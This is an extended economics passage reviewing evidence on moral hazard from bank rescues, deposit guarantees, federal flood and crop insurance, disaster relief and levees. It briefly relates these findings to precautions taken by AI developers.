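The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) uses financial statements and the prices of debt, shares and share options to estimate how likely insolvency was for six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. It then compares those estimates with what the banks paid to borrow to work out the chance of no rescue. That chance was only about 5 per cent before the crisis, then rose to around 10 per cent and eventually to as much as 20. Darrell Duffie has written elsewhere that before 2008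 creditors competed to lend to such firms for almost nothing because they didn't believe the government would let them fail.

The same model still puts the chance of a rescue at roughly 87 per cent on average, down from 95. Creditors care about the chance of no rescue, which has grown from 5 per cent to 13, so at the same risk of insolvency they should charge about 2.6 times as much. This fits the main result of Berndt and colleagues, that borrowing became roughly 170 per cent more expensive, or 2.7 times as expensive, after they controlled for insolvency risk. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, cites the paper in support of its view that the reforms worked. They did have an effect, but a rescue is still very likely on this estimate. The 87 per cent is above the two-thirds at which the imaginary bank in the previous section stopped gambling, though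 that threshold came from invented numbers.

The IMF found in 2014 that the implicit subsidy to big American banks was still larger than before the crisis, which seems to contradict the fall in creditors' expectations of a rescue. Part of the explanation may be that investors had learned that big banks can fail. Suppose the fair charge for a bank's risk was 10 basis points before the crisis and 40 afterwards. If creditors saw a 95 per cent chance of rescue before the crisis, they would have charged 9.5 basis points less than the fair rate. If they saw an 87 per cent chance afterwards, they would have charged about 35 less. The subsidy would have more than tripled even though creditors thought a rescue less likely.

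The most recent estimate for Europe comes from *Systemic at Home* (Deen and Dimitrov, 2026), a Dutch central bank working paper covering 32 large banks in 13 countries from 2008 to 2024. Banks whose assets exceeded half of their home country's GDP had an average swap spread of 75 basis points, against about 300 for the others. Most of this gap arose because the other banks were weaker and more often in countries such as Greece and Italy, not because of expected rescues. After controlling for capital, loan quality, profits, liquidity and location, Deen and Dimitrov found that spreads were about 31.5 per cent lower for the banks above that threshold. Without the expected support, these banks' average spread would have been about 110 basis points, roughly 35 higher.

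The study also found that being on the official list of globally important institutions brought banks no borrowing discount, after accounting for their finances and home countries. Investors seemed to care about a bank's size relative to the state that would have to rescue it. Consistent with this, the discount shrank when investors became more worried about the home government's own debts. As a share of the spread, the discount has not fallen in recent years, even though Europe introduced new rules after the crisis for imposing losses on creditors. It was about 39 per cent from 2014 onwards.

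The discount is no longer statistically significant if one draws the line for a "large" bank at 10 or 80 per cent of GDP instead of 50. Deen and Dimitrov attribute this to the small number of banks on one side of the line, which is plausible in a sample of only 32. The estimate is also relative to smaller banks, so if creditors expect some help for those too, the full discount for large banks is bigger. This is one reason why 31.5 per cent in Europe and 87 per cent in the United States are not comparable. Berndt and colleagues estimated how likely a rescue was, while Deen and Dimitrov estimated how much more likely it was for a large bank than for other banks.

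Evidence from a single bank, UBS in Switzerland, is similar. In *Pricing liquidity support*, Isch-Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt estimate that UBS saved at least $2.9 billion in 2022 by being too big to fail. The estimate comes from a standard credit model based on Merton's work, with cautious assumptions about how much creditors would recover and how volatile the bank's assets were, according to an earlier summary, *Liquidity Crisis Support made in Switzerland and the Too-big-to-fail Subsidy* (Niepelt, Monnet and Taudien, 2025).

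Nearly all careful studies find that banks expected to be rescued can borrow at a discount. The discount was largest during the financial crisis and has since fallen further in the United States than in Europe. But cheaper borrowing doesn't necessarily lead banks to take more risk, so evidence about risk-taking has to come from what banks did.

### Evidence from Germany

*Do "Too-Big-to-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk? (2014)*, a post by staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses a credit agency's ratings of expected government support to test whether banks lend more recklessly when a rescue becomes more likely. When the support rating rose by one notch, the average bank's share of impaired loans, those that borrowers are unlikely to repay in full, rose by about 8 per cent. The effect grew over time and was still there two years later. It also appeared among American banks alone, and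 in loans that banks had written off.

The bad loans followed the change in rating, which suggests that the expectation of rescue contributed to them. But an agency may raise a bank's support rating because the bank has grown or merged with a rival, and either could worsen its loans without moral hazard. To isolate the effect of rescue expectations, economists need something that changes the chance of a rescue but doesn't otherwise affect how the bank behaves.

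Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used German regional politics to estimate how the expectation of rescue affected bank risk-taking. Their data covered every recorded injection of emergency capital and every distressed exit among German banks from 1995 to 2006. They argued that local political conditions affected a bank's risk only by changing its chance of rescue. So if banks took more risk where politics made rescue likelier, the expectation of rescue was probably the cause. Raising that expectation by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a fairly low and a fairly high expectation, increased the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

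Suppose that banks with high expectations of rescue are always rescued, that the others never are, and that a rescue halves the harm done by a failure. If the banks had not become riskier, rescues would have cut the expected harm from 6.6 to 3.3. Because distress is more common, the expected harm falls only to 4.7, so the extra risk offsets about 42 per cent of the benefit. Rescues would still reduce the total harm as long as each one prevented more than about 30 per cent of the damage from a failure. This calculation ignores the cost to taxpayers, and real expectations differ less sharply than "always" and "never". But it shows that moral hazard can be large enough to worry about and still leave rescues better than no rescues.

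The estimate is weakest in assuming that politics affects bank risk only through rescues. Municipalities own Germany's savings banks, and local politicians often sit on their supervisory boards. A politician who helps to save a bank may earlier have pressed it to lend to a struggling local employer. Politics would then have made the bank riskier directly, and the estimated effect of rescue expectations would be too high.

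A lawsuit over those savings banks provides a better test. Government guarantees had protected the banks' creditors, and in 2001, after a challenge under European law, the authorities agreed to remove the guarantees. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) matched the banks with the companies they lent to, to see who got credit before and after the change.

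The banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, an index of how far a company is from bankruptcy, improved by 7.5 per cent, and the average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent. The remaining borrowers paid 46 basis points more in interest, although they were safer. Investors also took the announcement seriously. The published version, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking (2014)*, adds that the spreads on savings banks' bonds rose right after it, while those of a comparison group didn't change.

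This design comes closer to an experiment than any other in the field. The guarantee ended because of a dispute about competition law, so the banks' own riskiness didn't determine when it ended or which banks lost it. Investors and borrowers also reacted as moral hazard would predict. The banks moderately changed whom they lent to, but the change wasn't purely a gain, since some of the companies that lost credit may have been worth lending to.

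Rescue expectations could have raised or lowered risk-taking. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers noted that a guarantee makes creditors less vigilant but also raises the future profits that owners would lose if the bank failed. Which effect is stronger depends on the bank.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* studied the same reform and reached the opposite conclusion. It attributes the savings banks' higher borrowing costs to trouble at the Landesbanken, the regional state banks, which had lost their own guarantees and passed the extra cost through the public banking network. The savings banks became less valuable to run and took more risk. In this account, creditors weren't charging banks more for careless lending, so the reform removed the savings banks' guarantees without giving them a new reason to be careful.

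Both could be partly right. A bank can drop its weakest business customers and still become riskier overall, for example by taking more risk in its other investments. It seems reasonable to give more weight to the evidence on individual borrowers because it is more direct, but it covers only those loans, not the rest of each bank's business. Removing a guarantee also reduces banks' future profits, which is likely to work against the hoped-for reduction in risk-taking.

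### The insured banks of the farm states

The most alarming case comes from the United States before Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933. Several states had their own insurance schemes, each covering only some of the state's banks. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) compared the insured banks with uninsured ones nearby. The comparison is strong because both kinds of bank lent to similar farmers and faced the same changes in crop prices.

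When crop prices soared during the First World War, insured banks increased their risk of insolvency and competed hard for their uninsured neighbours' deposits. Before deposit insurance, depositors had disciplined banks by moving their money when a bank looked shaky, but insured depositors no longer needed to. According to the Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits*, a summary of the research, deposits flowed most strongly into insured banks in the counties that gained most from the price boom, and the banks mostly used the money to make new loans. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed, with especially high losses.

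These guarantees were explicit, but the funds behind them couldn't pay, and depositors were left with losses. So a guarantee can encourage risk even if it turns out to be worthless, as long as people believe in it. The federal insurance fund is also small, holding about $75 billion against roughly $7 trillion of guaranteed deposits in 2016, according to Calomiris and Jaremski, but federal taxpayers stand behind it.

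The effect here was much larger than in Germany, and its causes probably reinforced each other. Depositors stopped watching the banks just as a boom made reckless lending look safe. The insured banks were also all exposed to crop prices, so they failed together, and a fund of that size could not have saved them all. The case shows how badly a guarantee can go wrong, but it is not typical.

### Banks that had no guarantee

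A guarantee may also affect banks it doesn't cover, because banks compete for deposits. A guaranteed bank can borrow cheaply, so it can offer savers higher rates or charge borrowers lower ones. Its unprotected rivals then earn lower profits, which gives them more reason to take risks.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested whether expected rescues affected risk-taking in a large sample of banks from OECD countries. They used credit ratings to judge which banks investors expected governments to save, then calculated the market share of each bank's protected competitors. Banks took much more risk when their protected competitors had a larger market share. The protected banks showed no sign of extra risk-taking, unless the state owned them outright.

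The cleanest test of moral hazard, from Germany, used publicly owned savings banks, the same kind of bank in which the broader study found it. A private bank with shareholders and valuable future profits to protect might respond less to a guarantee. However, comparing protected banks with unprotected ones can understate the harm. If a guarantee makes both groups riskier, the difference between them may be close to zero even as the whole system becomes more dangerous.

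The OECD study isn't conclusive on its own. Ratings are a rough guide to what investors expect, and countries where protected banks dominate may differ from others in ways that also make their unprotected banks riskier. Still, its finding is a good reason to measure the risk of a whole industry, not just the firms with a guarantee.

### What happened after the 2008 rescue

Most of the evidence on banks that actually received public money comes from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the American rescue of 2008, which helped more than 700 firms. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) uses data on which banks applied for the money to compare those that received it with applicants that did not. This is better than comparing recipients with banks in general, because healthy and troubled banks might differ in whether they choose to apply.

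The aided banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities after getting the aid. This would have been hard for regulators to see in the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own money with its assets and gives riskier asset classes more weight. If all company loans have the same weight, a bank can swap a loan to a sound company for one to a shaky company without changing its ratio. Duchin and Sosyura found that most of the shift was within asset classes. The aided banks looked safer by the official ratios, but their shares became more volatile and their risk of default rose.

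The slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, an early version of the study, report that extra risk in the banks' assets more than cancelled the benefit of lower debt. Risk rose more at banks with weaker governance. The slides also report that the aided banks' beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the crisis changed the betas of many banks, aided or not. The comparison with other applicants is much better evidence.

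Even that comparison leaves room for doubt, because officials didn't hand out the money at random. They also wanted banks to lend more in a recession, which probably meant lending to some riskier borrowers. Some of what looks like moral hazard may therefore be banks doing what the government asked.

Berger, Roman and Sedunov (2017), in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, compared aided banks with other banks over the same period and found that the same programme significantly reduced the aided banks' contributions to the risk of the whole financial system failing. This was mainly because the aid gave the banks more capital to absorb losses. The reductions were greatest at larger and safer banks in healthier local economies. Berger and colleagues report that the result held after they allowed for the fact that the aid hadn't gone to banks by chance.

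This finding deserves as much weight as the evidence on riskier lending, and the two are less contradictory than they seem. A bank can make riskier loans and still be less likely to bring down others if its extra capital covers its losses. More capital can also make the owners more careful, although the effect is smaller if the state supplied it. But the studies disagree about whether the extra capital was enough. Duchin and Sosyura found that aided banks became more likely to default.

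*Bank bailout under TARP in the US* found no meaningful change in tail risk, the danger of extreme losses. This could mean that the extra capital and the riskier lending roughly cancelled out, or that neither had much effect on extreme losses. Investors welcomed the programme's announcement but tended to sell a bank's shares when it received money, and they sold more when the sum was larger. They seem to have taken the money as a sign of trouble.

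These studies all describe what followed one rescue in the middle of a crisis, long after creditors and owners had made the choices that an expected rescue might have influenced. Esade's *Risky business*, a summary from a Spanish business school, describes work by Del Viva and colleagues on the longer period from 1980 to 2014. They asked whether bank shares behaved like lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain, and concluded that bailouts encouraged rescued banks to take risks. Esade also notes that Duchin and Sosyura had left out the largest banks. The best-known evidence of riskier lending after the 2008 rescue therefore comes from banks that few people had thought too big to fail, while the best evidence of cheap borrowing comes from the largest banks.

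## What flood insurance and disaster relief did to private precaution

Banks that expect a rescue mostly respond by lending more riskily or borrowing more. A household that expects help after a flood can become careless in more ways. It can buy less insurance, move nearer the water, or leave its boiler in a basement that floods. A farmer who expects payment for a failed crop can keep planting varieties that can't tolerate heat. Economists have studied all these responses, mostly in the United States, where the federal government sells flood insurance and also helps people who haven't bought any.

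### Flood insurance sold below cost

Ordinary American home insurance doesn't cover floods, so Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. A town joins by adopting minimum rules for building on its flood plain. Its residents can then buy cover of up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for belongings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Millions facing flood risks lack coverage as federal insurance costs climb* (2026). Horn (2026) told a House subcommittee, in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*, that the programme had 4.57 million policies covering $1.3 trillion of property at the end of 2025. It collects about $4.6 billion a year from policyholders.

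The programme's premiums are supposed to pay for all claims and costs, but they have been too low for the risk. Horn, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, attributes this to Congress's design of the programme. Congress wanted rates to be both "risk-based" and "reasonable", and ordered discounts for some owners without replacing the lost revenue. FEMA, the disaster agency that runs the programme, priced policies by a few broad characteristics such as flood zone, so the owner of a low-lying house could pay much the same as the owner of a safer one nearby. Premiums also didn't build up enough money for the worst years, because the programme could borrow from the Treasury instead. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the expected one-year shortfall at $0.7 billion. Since April 2023 FEMA has priced every policy by the features of the individual property, which brings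 premiums closer to the risk.

Suppose a family values a plot by the river at $1,500 a year more than a similar plot on a hill, but floods by the river will cost $2,000 a year on average. If flood insurance cost $2,000 a year, the family would choose the hill. At a discounted premium of $1,000, it chooses the river and gains $500 a year, while the insurance programme loses an average of $1,000 a year. Once insured, the family also has less reason to raise the house above flood level, unless doing so cuts its premium.

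### The taxpayers behind the programme

For decades the programme borrowed little, and by the end of the 2003 fiscal year it owed the Treasury nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) reports that after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, Congress raised the cap on the programme's borrowing from $1.5 billion to $18.5 billion that November, to about $20.8 billion four months later, and to $30.425 billion in 2013, after Hurricane Sandy. In September 2017 the programme reached that cap too, with claims from three more hurricanes still to pay. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt the following month.

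In March 2026 the National Flood Insurance Program owed $22.525 billion and could borrow another $7.9 billion. It pays about $619 million a year in interest, roughly 13 per cent of its revenue. Since 2005 it has paid $6.17 billion in interest and only $2.82 billion of principal. FEMA told Congress in 2024 that the programme, as currently set up, could not repay the debt within ten years.

On paper, only current and future policyholders owe the flood insurance program's debt. But taxpayers have already absorbed $16 billion that no law had committed them to pay, so policyholders have an implicit public guarantee as well as an explicit contract. Congress extended that guarantee right after major hurricanes, when refusing would have left insured families without their money. The official in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example builds a levee for the same reason. The guarantee probably has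 little effect on policyholders' own choices, since they have a contract either way. It matters more for the politicians who set the rules, because they can keep premiums low and leave the bill to whoever is in office after the next big storm.

The programme also depends on short-term extensions from Congress, which passed 35 of them between the end of the 2017 fiscal year and March 2026. The programme lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025. During a lapse its borrowing limit drops to $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?*. It already owes far more than that, so it would have to pay claims out of premiums and reserves. The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending law of September 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee says runs until 11 December at the latest. On 20 November negotiators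 were no closer to agreeing on a replacement for that law, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

### Disaster relief as an expectation

Unlike flood insurance, disaster relief has no premium or contract. After a disaster, a governor can ask the president for a disaster declaration. If the declaration includes aid to individuals, FEMA can give grants to households. The Small Business Administration also lends to homeowners at low rates. In June 2026 it offered people in parts of Idaho up to $500,000 to repair or replace a home, at rates as low as 2.875 per cent. A family that borrowed $100,000 at that rate instead of 7 per cent would save about $4,100 in interest in the first year, but it would still have to repay the $100,000.

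The president or FEMA can refuse disaster aid. Floods in July 2026 swamped homes in Texas, some for the second time in two years, and FEMA at first denied the survivors individual aid, according to Money Talks News' *When Trump's FEMA Says No to Disaster Aid*. The article also cites an E&E News count of requests for disaster declarations in President Trump's second term up to March 2026, in which he approved 89 per cent of requests from states under full Republican control and 23 per cent from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators. The White House denied that politics played any role.

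Even when the president approves disaster aid, some of the money goes to collective needs such as clearing debris, so a household without insurance may get little. Ronald Conley, whose Kentucky home flooded in July 2022, had no flood insurance and relied on housing from FEMA, church groups and donations. The Los Angeles Times reported that he moved back in September 2026.

Flood insurance can cause moral hazard among the people who buy it. Disaster relief can lead other people to decide they don't need insurance, which is called charity hazard. Researchers have to separate the two because they often affect different households.

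### Buying less insurance

Only 2.4 per cent of American properties have federal flood insurance, although 8.4 per cent face severe or extreme flood risk, according to an Associated Press analysis in the Los Angeles Times. In eastern Kentucky, 2.1 per cent are insured and nearly half face that level of risk. Factors other than charity hazard may explain the low coverage. People in the riskiest uninsured places tend to be poor, and FEMA's maps understate the danger in some of those places. The number of policies has also fallen by about 500,000 in five years, largely because prices rose.

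Comparing places that got relief with places that didn't would hide any charity hazard, because relief goes to places that have just flooded, and a flood reminds people there to buy insurance. In *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) instead compared places with themselves over time, using annual flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011 and data on FEMA grants and disaster loans. They also used instrumental variables, which isolate changes in aid that come from something unrelated to demand for insurance.

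Their earlier working paper estimated that each extra $1,000 in the average grant in a ZIP code reduced the average person's demand for cover by up to $6,000, according to *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*, a summary by the think tank R Street. The six-to-one ratio makes the effect look larger than it is, because a grant is paid in full, while cover is only the most a policy would pay. The average federal policy now covers about $284,000, so $6,000 is around 2 per cent of it, though policies were smaller when the data were collected. A family that reduces its cover loses out only if a flood does more damage than its remaining cover, which few floods do.

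*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that counties receiving federal payouts had 5.2 per cent more flood policies the following year, and that the total value insured rose by 4.6 per cent. This looks like the opposite of what Kousky and colleagues found, but the figures imply that the average policy became about 0.6 per cent smaller, which is consistent with their finding. Relief might bring in new customers while making people buy slightly less cover.

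The new customers may not have changed their minds about flood risk. Kousky (2016) points out in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* that people who receive federal aid have to maintain flood insurance afterwards. This rule probably accounts for some of the increase. A government that attaches such a condition can give relief and still get more people insured, at least while it enforces the condition.

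Wharton's *Characteristics of Insurance Purchasers* (2017) found that surveyed households that had received federal disaster assistance in the past were less likely to carry insurance. This fits charity hazard, in which people insure less because they expect relief, but people who were uninsured in the past also needed more assistance and may simply have remained uninsured. Low-income homeowners also bought less insurance, and people who did buy it said they wanted peace of mind, which uncertain relief can't provide.

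Charity hazard can affect governments too. Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt studied 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries from 1979 to 2012 and found that past foreign aid reduced recipients' incentives to take protective measures, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*. Officials deciding whether to build a flood wall in a poor country often know that donors will send help after a flood, and the wall would use up money they need for other things.

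### Moving towards the water

Peralta and Scott (2024), in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, tested whether subsidised insurance changes where people live. FEMA had to map a community's flood risk before its homeowners could get the programme's full benefit. The mapping took a long time, so some communities became eligible much sooner than others, for reasons Peralta and Scott argue had little to do with how fast they were growing. If so, the change in population when a community joined is a good measure of the insurance's effect.

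Joining the programme increased the population of communities overall, and the population grew by a further 5 per cent for each standard deviation of additional flood risk. If one of two towns of 10,000 people was a standard deviation riskier than the other, the programme would have added about 500 more people to the riskier town.

The extra residents may be newcomers or people who would otherwise have left. A family that rebuilds in the same place because its policy pays for the work is as exposed to the next flood as one that has just arrived. The main doubt about the estimate is that FEMA may have first mapped places where it expected a lot of building, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. But that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was larger in riskier places.

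Flood insurance can bring more people to the water and still reduce total damage, because a town that joins the programme also has to adopt building rules. FEMA credits the programme's standards with preventing almost $2.4 billion of flood losses a year. Suppose the rules cut expected damage per household by 20 per cent, an invented figure, and cheap insurance increases the number of households by 5 per cent. Total damage then falls to 0.80 × 1.05, or 84 per cent of what it was. The extra households have offset one-fifth of the reduction, so damage falls by 16 per cent instead of 20.

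The subsidy makes waterfront living cheaper for wealthier homeowners, while many poorer households in flood-prone places have too little insurance and can't afford to leave, according to WLRN's *Federal flood insurance carries two moral hazards* (2026), an article by a disaster-recovery researcher. The article calls both patterns moral hazard, but the second is better described as poverty, since a family that can't afford to move or insure its home isn't taking a risk because it expects someone else to pay.

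### Adapting less to heat

Moral hazard looks larger on farms. The federal government subsidises insurance against poor harvests, and between 1989 and 2013 the subsidy rose from 20 to 60 per cent of the premium. The farmer's share of a $10,000 premium fell from $8,000 to $4,000, and many more farmers signed up.

American corn and soybean yields have risen a lot on average but have remained about as vulnerable to extreme heat, even though farmers had ample opportunity to adapt. In *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, Annan and Schlenker (2015) examined whether insurance could explain this. They combined each county's yields with the share of its planted land that was insured, and found that extreme heat damaged insured corn and soybeans significantly more than uninsured ones. An insured farmer who pays for irrigation or a hardier variety bears the full cost,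 while the insurer gets much of the benefit.

Regmi and Tack (2018) studied unirrigated fields in Kansas, using records from individual farms between 1993 and 2015. They estimated that insured corn was 38 per cent more sensitive to extreme heat than uninsured corn, and insured wheat 74 per cent more sensitive. By these estimates, a hot spell that cut an uninsured harvest by 10 per cent would cut an insured corn harvest by about 14 per cent and an insured wheat harvest by about 17 per cent. The figures come from conference slides.

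Some of this difference might be due to who buys insurance. Resources for the Future's *More Farmers Are Enrolling in Crop Insurance Due to Extreme Heat* (2026) found that when extreme heat lowers corn and soybean yields, more farmers enrol the next year. The farms that heat hurts most may therefore be the most likely to be insured, and they would look more sensitive to heat even if insurance changed nobody's behaviour. This is a serious objection to simply comparing insured and uninsured farms, but it is weaker when researchers follow the same county or farm over many years, because the soil and climate stay roughly the same while the insurance changes. It seems reasonable to believe that crop insurance makes farmers adapt less, but not to treat 38 or 74 per cent as precise.

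According to the same release, greater enrolment also protects rural jobs, including jobs outside farming. Insurance can be worth having even if it makes farmers less careful, just as bank rescues can be worthwhile even if they make banks less careful.

Crop insurance is a contract, so we can learn little from it about how people behave when they merely hope for help. But Congress has often voted disaster aid to farmers after bad harvests, whether or not they were insured. *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* (Deryugina and Kirwan, 2018) found that expecting this aid had an important effect on whether farmers bought insurance and reduced their spending on farm inputs. The farmers' situation resembles that of the son in Buchanan's example, who doesn't save for the rent because he expects his mother to pay it.

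This is the closest parallel to an implicit bank guarantee in the evidence on farms and floods, because nobody had promised the farmers anything. The drop in spending is in one sense more cautious, since a farmer who buys less fertiliser has less money at risk in a drought. But he is also putting less effort into his harvest because he expects someone else to cover part of the loss, as the Samaritan's dilemma predicts.

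### Protecting the home

Moral hazard has been much harder to find among households. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, used surveys from Germany and the United States to test whether people with disaster insurance did less to reduce damage from disasters. They applied four statistical models to two kinds of natural hazard and concluded that moral hazard was absent.

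A single survey can miss changes over time, such as a homeowner letting flood protection deteriorate after buying insurance. *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) therefore followed German households across several surveys. It again found no overall sign of moral hazard, and insured households remained more likely to have protected their homes. *Insights into the complementarity of natural disaster insurance purchases*, a survey of 2,976 Paris residents in 2018, found a similar link between flood-proofing a home and having comprehensive insurance.

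The evidence from New York is more mixed. Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2019), in *Protecting against disaster risks*, surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners there after Hurricane Sandy. Insured owners were more likely to have taken measures well before any flood threatened, the opposite of what moral hazard predicts. But insurance seemed to replace the precautions people take when a flood is close, and Botzen and colleagues suggest that insured people may need incentives or regulations to take them. This difference is plausible because owners can raise their electrics at leisure, perhaps while renovating, whereas carrying furniture upstairs as the water rises is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, and insured owners have good reason to leave it behind.

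These surveys can show that insured people are careful without showing that insurance leaves their care unchanged. Cautious people tend to buy insurance and also to protect their homes. Imagine 100 cautious owners and 100 relaxed ones, and suppose that insurance lowers everyone's chance of protecting the house by 10 percentage points:

| Type of owner | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
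| Cautious | 40 of 80 protect their homes | 12 of 20 protect their homes |
| Relaxed | 2 of 20 protect their homes | 16 of 80 protect their homes |
| All | 42 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Insurance has made people less careful in each row, even though 42 of the insured owners protect their homes, compared with 28 of the uninsured. Someone using a survey that can't tell cautious owners from relaxed ones would conclude that there is no moral hazard.

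Researchers try to control for caution, and Hudson and colleagues used several models partly because no single one settles the question. Differences in caution still matter to a government considering extending cover to everyone, because people who choose insurance today are on average more careful than those it would newly cover.

Federal relief may be part of the reason careful people tend to be the ones with insurance. *Protecting against disaster risks* links this tendency to past flood damage, people's motives for reducing risk, and federal assistance crowding out insurance. If people who rely on relief skip both the policy and the flood barrier, those who buy insurance will look careful by comparison. Surveys that find no moral hazard among the insured may therefore be consistent with charity hazard among the uninsured.

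### Why the results differ

Relief has a limited effect on households' precautions, partly because it is small and uncertain. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage, and a family thinks it has an even chance of getting a $10,000 grant. On average it expects relief to cover 5 per cent of its loss, which gives it little reason to cancel its flood insurance. By contrast, creditors of the largest American banks still think a rescue is very likely, and a rescue would repay them in full. Some families may expect far more relief than they would get, because they have seen aid on television and have never applied for it.

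Surveys can also find no moral hazard because many people ignore rare disasters. Suppose a barrier costs $500 a year and would prevent $100,000 of flood damage that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. It saves $2,000 a year on average, so the owner should buy it. If she thinks the chance is only 0.1 per cent, she expects to save $100 a year and won't buy the barrier, whether or not she is insured. A researcher who compared her behaviour with and without insurance would find no moral hazard, even though she takes no precautions. A survey that finds no moral hazard is therefore weak evidence that people protect themselves well.

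Households also lose things that insurance doesn't replace. A flooded family may spend months in temporary housing, and it can't buy back its photographs. These losses give the family a reason to protect its house even if a policy pays for the repairs, just as future profits give a fully guaranteed bank a reason to be careful.

Farmers differ on all of these points. Heat damages crops often enough for a farmer to learn what it costs and what his policy pays, the losses are mostly money, and he can change his seed or his spending every year. So it's not surprising that crop insurance has a visible effect when home insurance mostly doesn't. The exception is that home insurance affects where households live, which fits the same explanation. People rarely think about flood barriers, but home buyers notice the premium because it is part of the monthly cost of a house.

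An AI developer employs people to weigh costs against profits, so in this respect it resembles the farmer more than the homeowner. But farmers can learn from a run of bad summers, and AI developers have no comparable experience. If a developer's managers have never seen an AI catastrophe and don't expect one, they may already be neglecting precautions, in which case a public promise to limit the damage would do little to reduce those precautions further.

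## How levees, seawalls and firefighting change where people build

A family that expects a grant after a flood still has to live through the flood. A levee keeps the water out of the house in most years, so the family has even less reason to avoid the river. Public resilience against AI also consists mostly of defences, like levees, rather than compensation.

### The levee effect

A river town might have water in its low streets every 20 years or so. Each flood ruins some carpets, and residents are reminded why the old houses stand on the hill. Then the town gets a levee that holds back all but the largest floods. The small losses stop, and a few decades later hardly anyone remembers them. The low land now looks as safe as any other and is closer to the shops, so builders put houses, a school and a clinic on it. Eventually a flood too big for the levee reaches far more property than the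 old floods did.

Geographers call this the levee effect and usually trace it to the American geographer Gilbert White, whose *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) argued that flood losses, unlike floods themselves, are largely the result of human action. White wanted the government to consider alternatives to dams and levees, such as keeping buildings off the lowest land.

Sixty years later the levees of New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina, and most of the city flooded. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, blamed what he called the safe development paradox, in which federal efforts to make hazardous areas safer had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic damage there. He also described a local government paradox, in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting the danger even though they answer to the residents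 who suffer most in a disaster. Burby thought careful local planning could reduce the losses.

### How much growth would cancel the benefit

Burby's paradox concerns how bad a single disaster can be. Levees may still reduce losses overall, because they also make disasters rarer.

Say the river town has $200 million of property on low ground, and any flood that gets in destroys a fifth of it. Without a levee, the chance of a flood is 1 in 20 each year, so the town loses $2 million a year on average. A levee that cuts the chance to 1 in 200 reduces the average loss to $200,000, provided nobody builds anything new. If people do build, some of the benefit disappears:

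| Property on low ground | Loss in one flood | Average loss a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million, no levee | $40 million | $2 million | |
| $200 million, with levee | $40 million | $0.2 million | 0% |
| $400 million, with levee | $80 million | $0.4 million | 11% |
| $1 billion, with levee | $200 million | $1 million | 44% |
| $2 billion, with levee | $400 million | $2 million | 100% |

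The levee reduces the average loss unless the property at risk grows more than tenfold. Over 200 years, if the property doubles, the town can expect one flood costing $80 million. Without the levee and the extra building, it would have expected ten floods costing $400 million in total.

The same arithmetic works for any defence. Let r be the factor by which the defence would cut the average loss if nobody changed their behaviour, and let G be the property at risk with the defence divided by the property that would have been at risk without it. The defence reduces the average loss as long as G is less than r, and

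offset = (G − 1) / (r − 1).

For an AI developer, G would measure the extra risk it takes because the defence exists.

The limit is often lower than the change in flood odds suggests, because a flood that gets past a levee can do more damage. Water from a broken levee can rise faster and higher than an ordinary flood, and owners who trusted the levee may have put their boilers in the basement. If a flood behind the levee destroys 60 per cent of the property instead of 20 per cent, r falls from 10 to 3.3.

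Average losses also don't reflect how much harder it is to recover from one huge loss than from many small ones. When the property has grown tenfold, the average loss is back to $2 million a year, but a single flood now costs $400 million and could bankrupt the town. On the other hand, people move behind a levee because they want to live there, and their gain is a benefit of the levee. A full accounting would include that gain, the cost of the levee and the risk of bankruptcy.

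### What happened behind real levees

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared housing development in areas that gained a levee and areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of development by more than 50 per cent. The effect shrank over time but lasted for decades.

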